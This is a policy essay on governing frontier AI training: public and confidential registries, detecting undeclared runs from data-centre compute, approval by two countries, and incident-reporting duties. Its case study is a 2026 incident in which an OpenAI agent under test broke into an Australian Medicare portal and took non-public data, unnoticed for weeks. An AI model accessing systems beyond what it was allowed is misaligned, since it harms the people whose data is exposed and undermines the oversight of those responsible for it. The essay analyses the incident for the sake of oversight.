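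These replies deal fairly well with trade secrets, but secrecy makes a registry less useful. Trial registration was useful largely because outsiders, such as the journalist who exposed He Jiankui, could read the entries. If an AI registry were wholly confidential, only officials could notice a late or implausible entry, and the European Commission, for example, has few staff to check entries. A foreign government would see nothing unless the home government chose to share the entries.

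Part of the record has to be public so that customers can check whether a model is registered. It would make sense to publish the developer's name, the date of registration, the approximate size of the training run and the names of the outside testers, and to share the rest only with governments. The most sensitive security details may not belong in the registry at all, because a single file describing the defences of every large training run would be a valuable target for spies.

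### Could anyone spot an undeclared run?

A large training run is harder to hide than an undeclared embryo experiment, which needs a laboratory bench, a microscope and a few people who keep quiet, and can take place in an ordinary-looking building. A training run needs a data centre that outsiders can often see from space, along with its gas turbines or its connection to a power plant. Belfield expects it to become increasingly obvious where such runs take place. He argues that a data centre drawing a gigawatt would be economical only for frontier training, although that may stop being true as more people use AI models and companies need more computing power to serve them.

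Officials could compare the data centres they can see with the runs that developers have declared. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. (These numbers are invented.) In 90 days the chips perform about

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the developer registered a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations for those 90 days, the entry accounts for only a sixth of the total. Officials could ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Belfield suggests similarly checking whether the declared dates, computing power, data and expected abilities are consistent with one another.

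The developer might truthfully answer that the chips were serving customers. A satellite image shows a building and its power supply but not the work inside, so this method is better at finding undeclared data centres than undeclared runs. It also misses a run spread over several smaller sites, and much of the later training that can add dangerous abilities. Officials would need the operator's records or access to the site to find out what the chips were doing. Even so, p, the chance of discovery, should be far higher for a large training run than for an experiment on a few embryos.

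### Approval in two countries

Through a registry, governments learn about a training run, but no one gains the power to refuse it. The Declaration of Helsinki and the CIOMS guidelines also require approval of a study by ethics committees in both the sponsor's country and the host country. For AI, the first approval would come from the country where the developer is based. The second could come from the country with the data centre or from each country where the developer offers the model.

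In a drug trial, the people at risk live in the host country, and the local committee knows something about their lives. The people at risk from a training run may live anywhere. A reviewer near the data centre can find out who has access and whether a contractor could copy the model, but knows no more than anyone else about the people the model might harm. A reviewer in a country where people will use the model can better judge its effects on them, because they know the local language, laws and computer systems.

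Existing plans only partly provide for double review. Trager and colleagues would have each company's home regulator oversee it and an international body check the regulator. Australia's plan is closer to a second review. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the country's new standards would apply to every frontier AI company seeking to operate there. Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess the models independently, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If the developer's home country also reviewed a model, the model would undergo two reviews without any treaty.

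### A training run where nobody can review it

Suppose a French company wants to train its next model in a country that has a large data centre and cheap electricity but no AI regulator, and both governments have signed an agreement that requires two approvals. The French reviewer approves the run on condition that the company tests the model's hacking ability after each fifth of the training and pauses training if that ability exceeds a set limit.

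Nobody in the host country can give the second approval. The government could let the French approval count for both, but then developers would have a reason to prefer countries without a reviewer. It could refuse all runs until it had its own reviewer, much as the WHO committee wanted for genome editing. That is safer, but the country might lose the investment or set up an office that approves everything. The company could pay for a reviewer, as CIOMS suggests for ethics committees, but that reviewer would find it hard to turn away one of the largest investors in the country.

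Borrowing a reviewer seems the best of these options. The host government could ask, say, the Japanese safety institute to examine the plan, but make the decision itself. Suppose the Japanese experts find that contractors at the site could copy the model's weights, and the host government refuses. The company can't go ahead with French approval alone, because it needs both approvals.

The company can improve its security and apply again, or it can take the plan to a third country. CIOMS leaves the second option open for drug trials. AI reviewers could close it by making each approval valid only for the data centre it names. To move the run, the company would have to return to the French reviewer, who would ask why. The registry would already list the site, so a false answer would be risky.

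If the French reviewer refuses and the host government approves, the run should also stop. The company might then set up a subsidiary in the host country and claim that the run is no longer French. To prevent this, the agreement would have to define the home country by who controls or pays for the run, a definition the Declaration of Helsinki lacks. If the whole company moved, France's main remaining leverage would be access to the French market.

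Sometimes both reviewers approve but set conflicting conditions. The French reviewer may require the company to keep its training records for five years, while the host country's law requires it to delete them after one. A joint panel could settle such disputes. It should not be able to overrule a refusal on safety grounds, or requiring a second approval would have very little effect.

Disagreements about release are simpler, because the developer can sell the model in one country and not the other. However, if the developer lets people download the weights, the two most lenient reviewers it can find decide for everyone.

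### Delay and the foreign veto

A second review will stop some safe runs. Suppose each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of safe runs and wrongly approves 30% of dangerous ones. If they judge independently, together they stop 19% of the safe runs (1 − 0.9²) and let through 9% of the dangerous ones (0.3²). In practice both would read the developer's file, so they would often make the same mistakes, and the gain in safety would be smaller.

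The delay is easier to reduce. If each review takes 60 days, a company that applies to one country after the other waits 120 days, and a rival that needs only one approval gains two months. The company could instead apply to both at once, while it is still planning the run. Belfield points out that testers who know the dates in advance can prepare, which might make later testing faster.

A powerful government seems much less likely to accept a foreign veto over its leading company. The United States is very unlikely to let a small country's regulator stop an American training run at home. But Australia can keep a model out of its own market without American consent, and a country that hosts a data centre can set conditions for using it. Second approvals are therefore most realistic for releases and for training runs that developers choose to carry out abroad.

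Even strict double review can leave out the country that suffers the harm. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website while the company was still training and testing the model. OpenAI is not based in Australia, and nobody has reported that the model was running there. A registry limited to released models would not have listed it either, because OpenAI had not released it.

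### The Medicare portal

The website was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* has the fullest chronology, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released on 23 November 2026. Dates are in Australian time, so the access on 19 June appears as 18 June in many other reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
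|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
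| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later in September and, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports, set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such cases. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to warn people even with partial information.

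On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, without publishing the full report. Albanese announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties, and the government plans to put the legislation to Parliament in 2027. He presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asked the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The federal police had not opened a criminal investigation.

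### What a notice duty would have changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the inquiry that the decision to notify was up to them, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia has not yet announced a time limit for reporting, but if the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, and OpenAI discovered the access on 12 August, it would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If Services Australia had then needed the same five days, it would have taken the portal offline by 20 August instead of 15 September. Anyone else who found the same weakness would have had almost four weeks less to use it.

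Only better monitoring, not the duty to report, could have shortened the 54 days between the access and 12 August, because OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon saying that the company had begun to watch its models in real time during tests, which let it warn the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours. A law could require such monitoring as well as reporting.

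An incident-reporting rule should also name who receives the reports. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox, and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days. One contact point in each country, staffed at weekends, would have saved some of that time at very little expense. The safety institutes' network could keep the list of contacts.

The notice should go directly to the affected country, with a copy to the developer's home government. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the American government. That would be useful, but if it were the only route, a country such as Australia would depend on the American government to pass the notice on. Other pairs of countries could set up channels like the one the United States and China agreed to open for AI incidents, provided they used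 them for small incidents too.

OpenAI's voluntary rules would not necessarily have been faster. The company published them in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify someone outside the company. The Medicare incident could easily have been one of these complex cases.

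Publication and notice also need separate deadlines. On 18 September an employee in the responsible minister's office worried that OpenAI might reveal the breach under the new framework, and the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Keeping a weakness secret until it is fixed is reasonable, but a government may also want silence to avoid embarrassment, so the law should set a date by which the incident must be made public.

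### Reasons to keep quiet

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This is a serious problem for any duty to report incidents, since a developer that stays silent may well avoid detection. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $20 million in lost business and legal fees, and a hidden incident has a 5% chance of being discovered. The company has a financial reason to report only if discovery would cost it more than $400 million ($20 million / 0.05).

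The government could raise fines or make honest reporting cheaper. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses. If such protections cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, a loss of $100 million on discovery would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. The review also recommended considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. These two ideas could conflict, because a company that fears prosecution will hesitate to hand over evidence. The government would have to decide how far prosecutors may use a company's own report.

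A reporting duty that begins at discovery also gives a careless developer a reason not to look for incidents, because searching is expensive. OpenAI said in early October that its review was costing more than $500,000 a day, and by then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia. A smaller developer could save a lot of money by never checking, unless the law required regular searches as well as prompt notice.

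Employees can raise the chance of discovery more cheaply than inspectors. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee may flag an incident, but the company's safety teams assess it. An outside channel like the one the WHO committee proposed would let an engineer report an incident that managers wanted to hide. If this raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 25%, the loss needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from $400 million to $80 million. The channel would have to accept reports from abroad and protect people who work under another country's law, because an engineer in San Francisco may be the only person who knows about a breach in Canberra.
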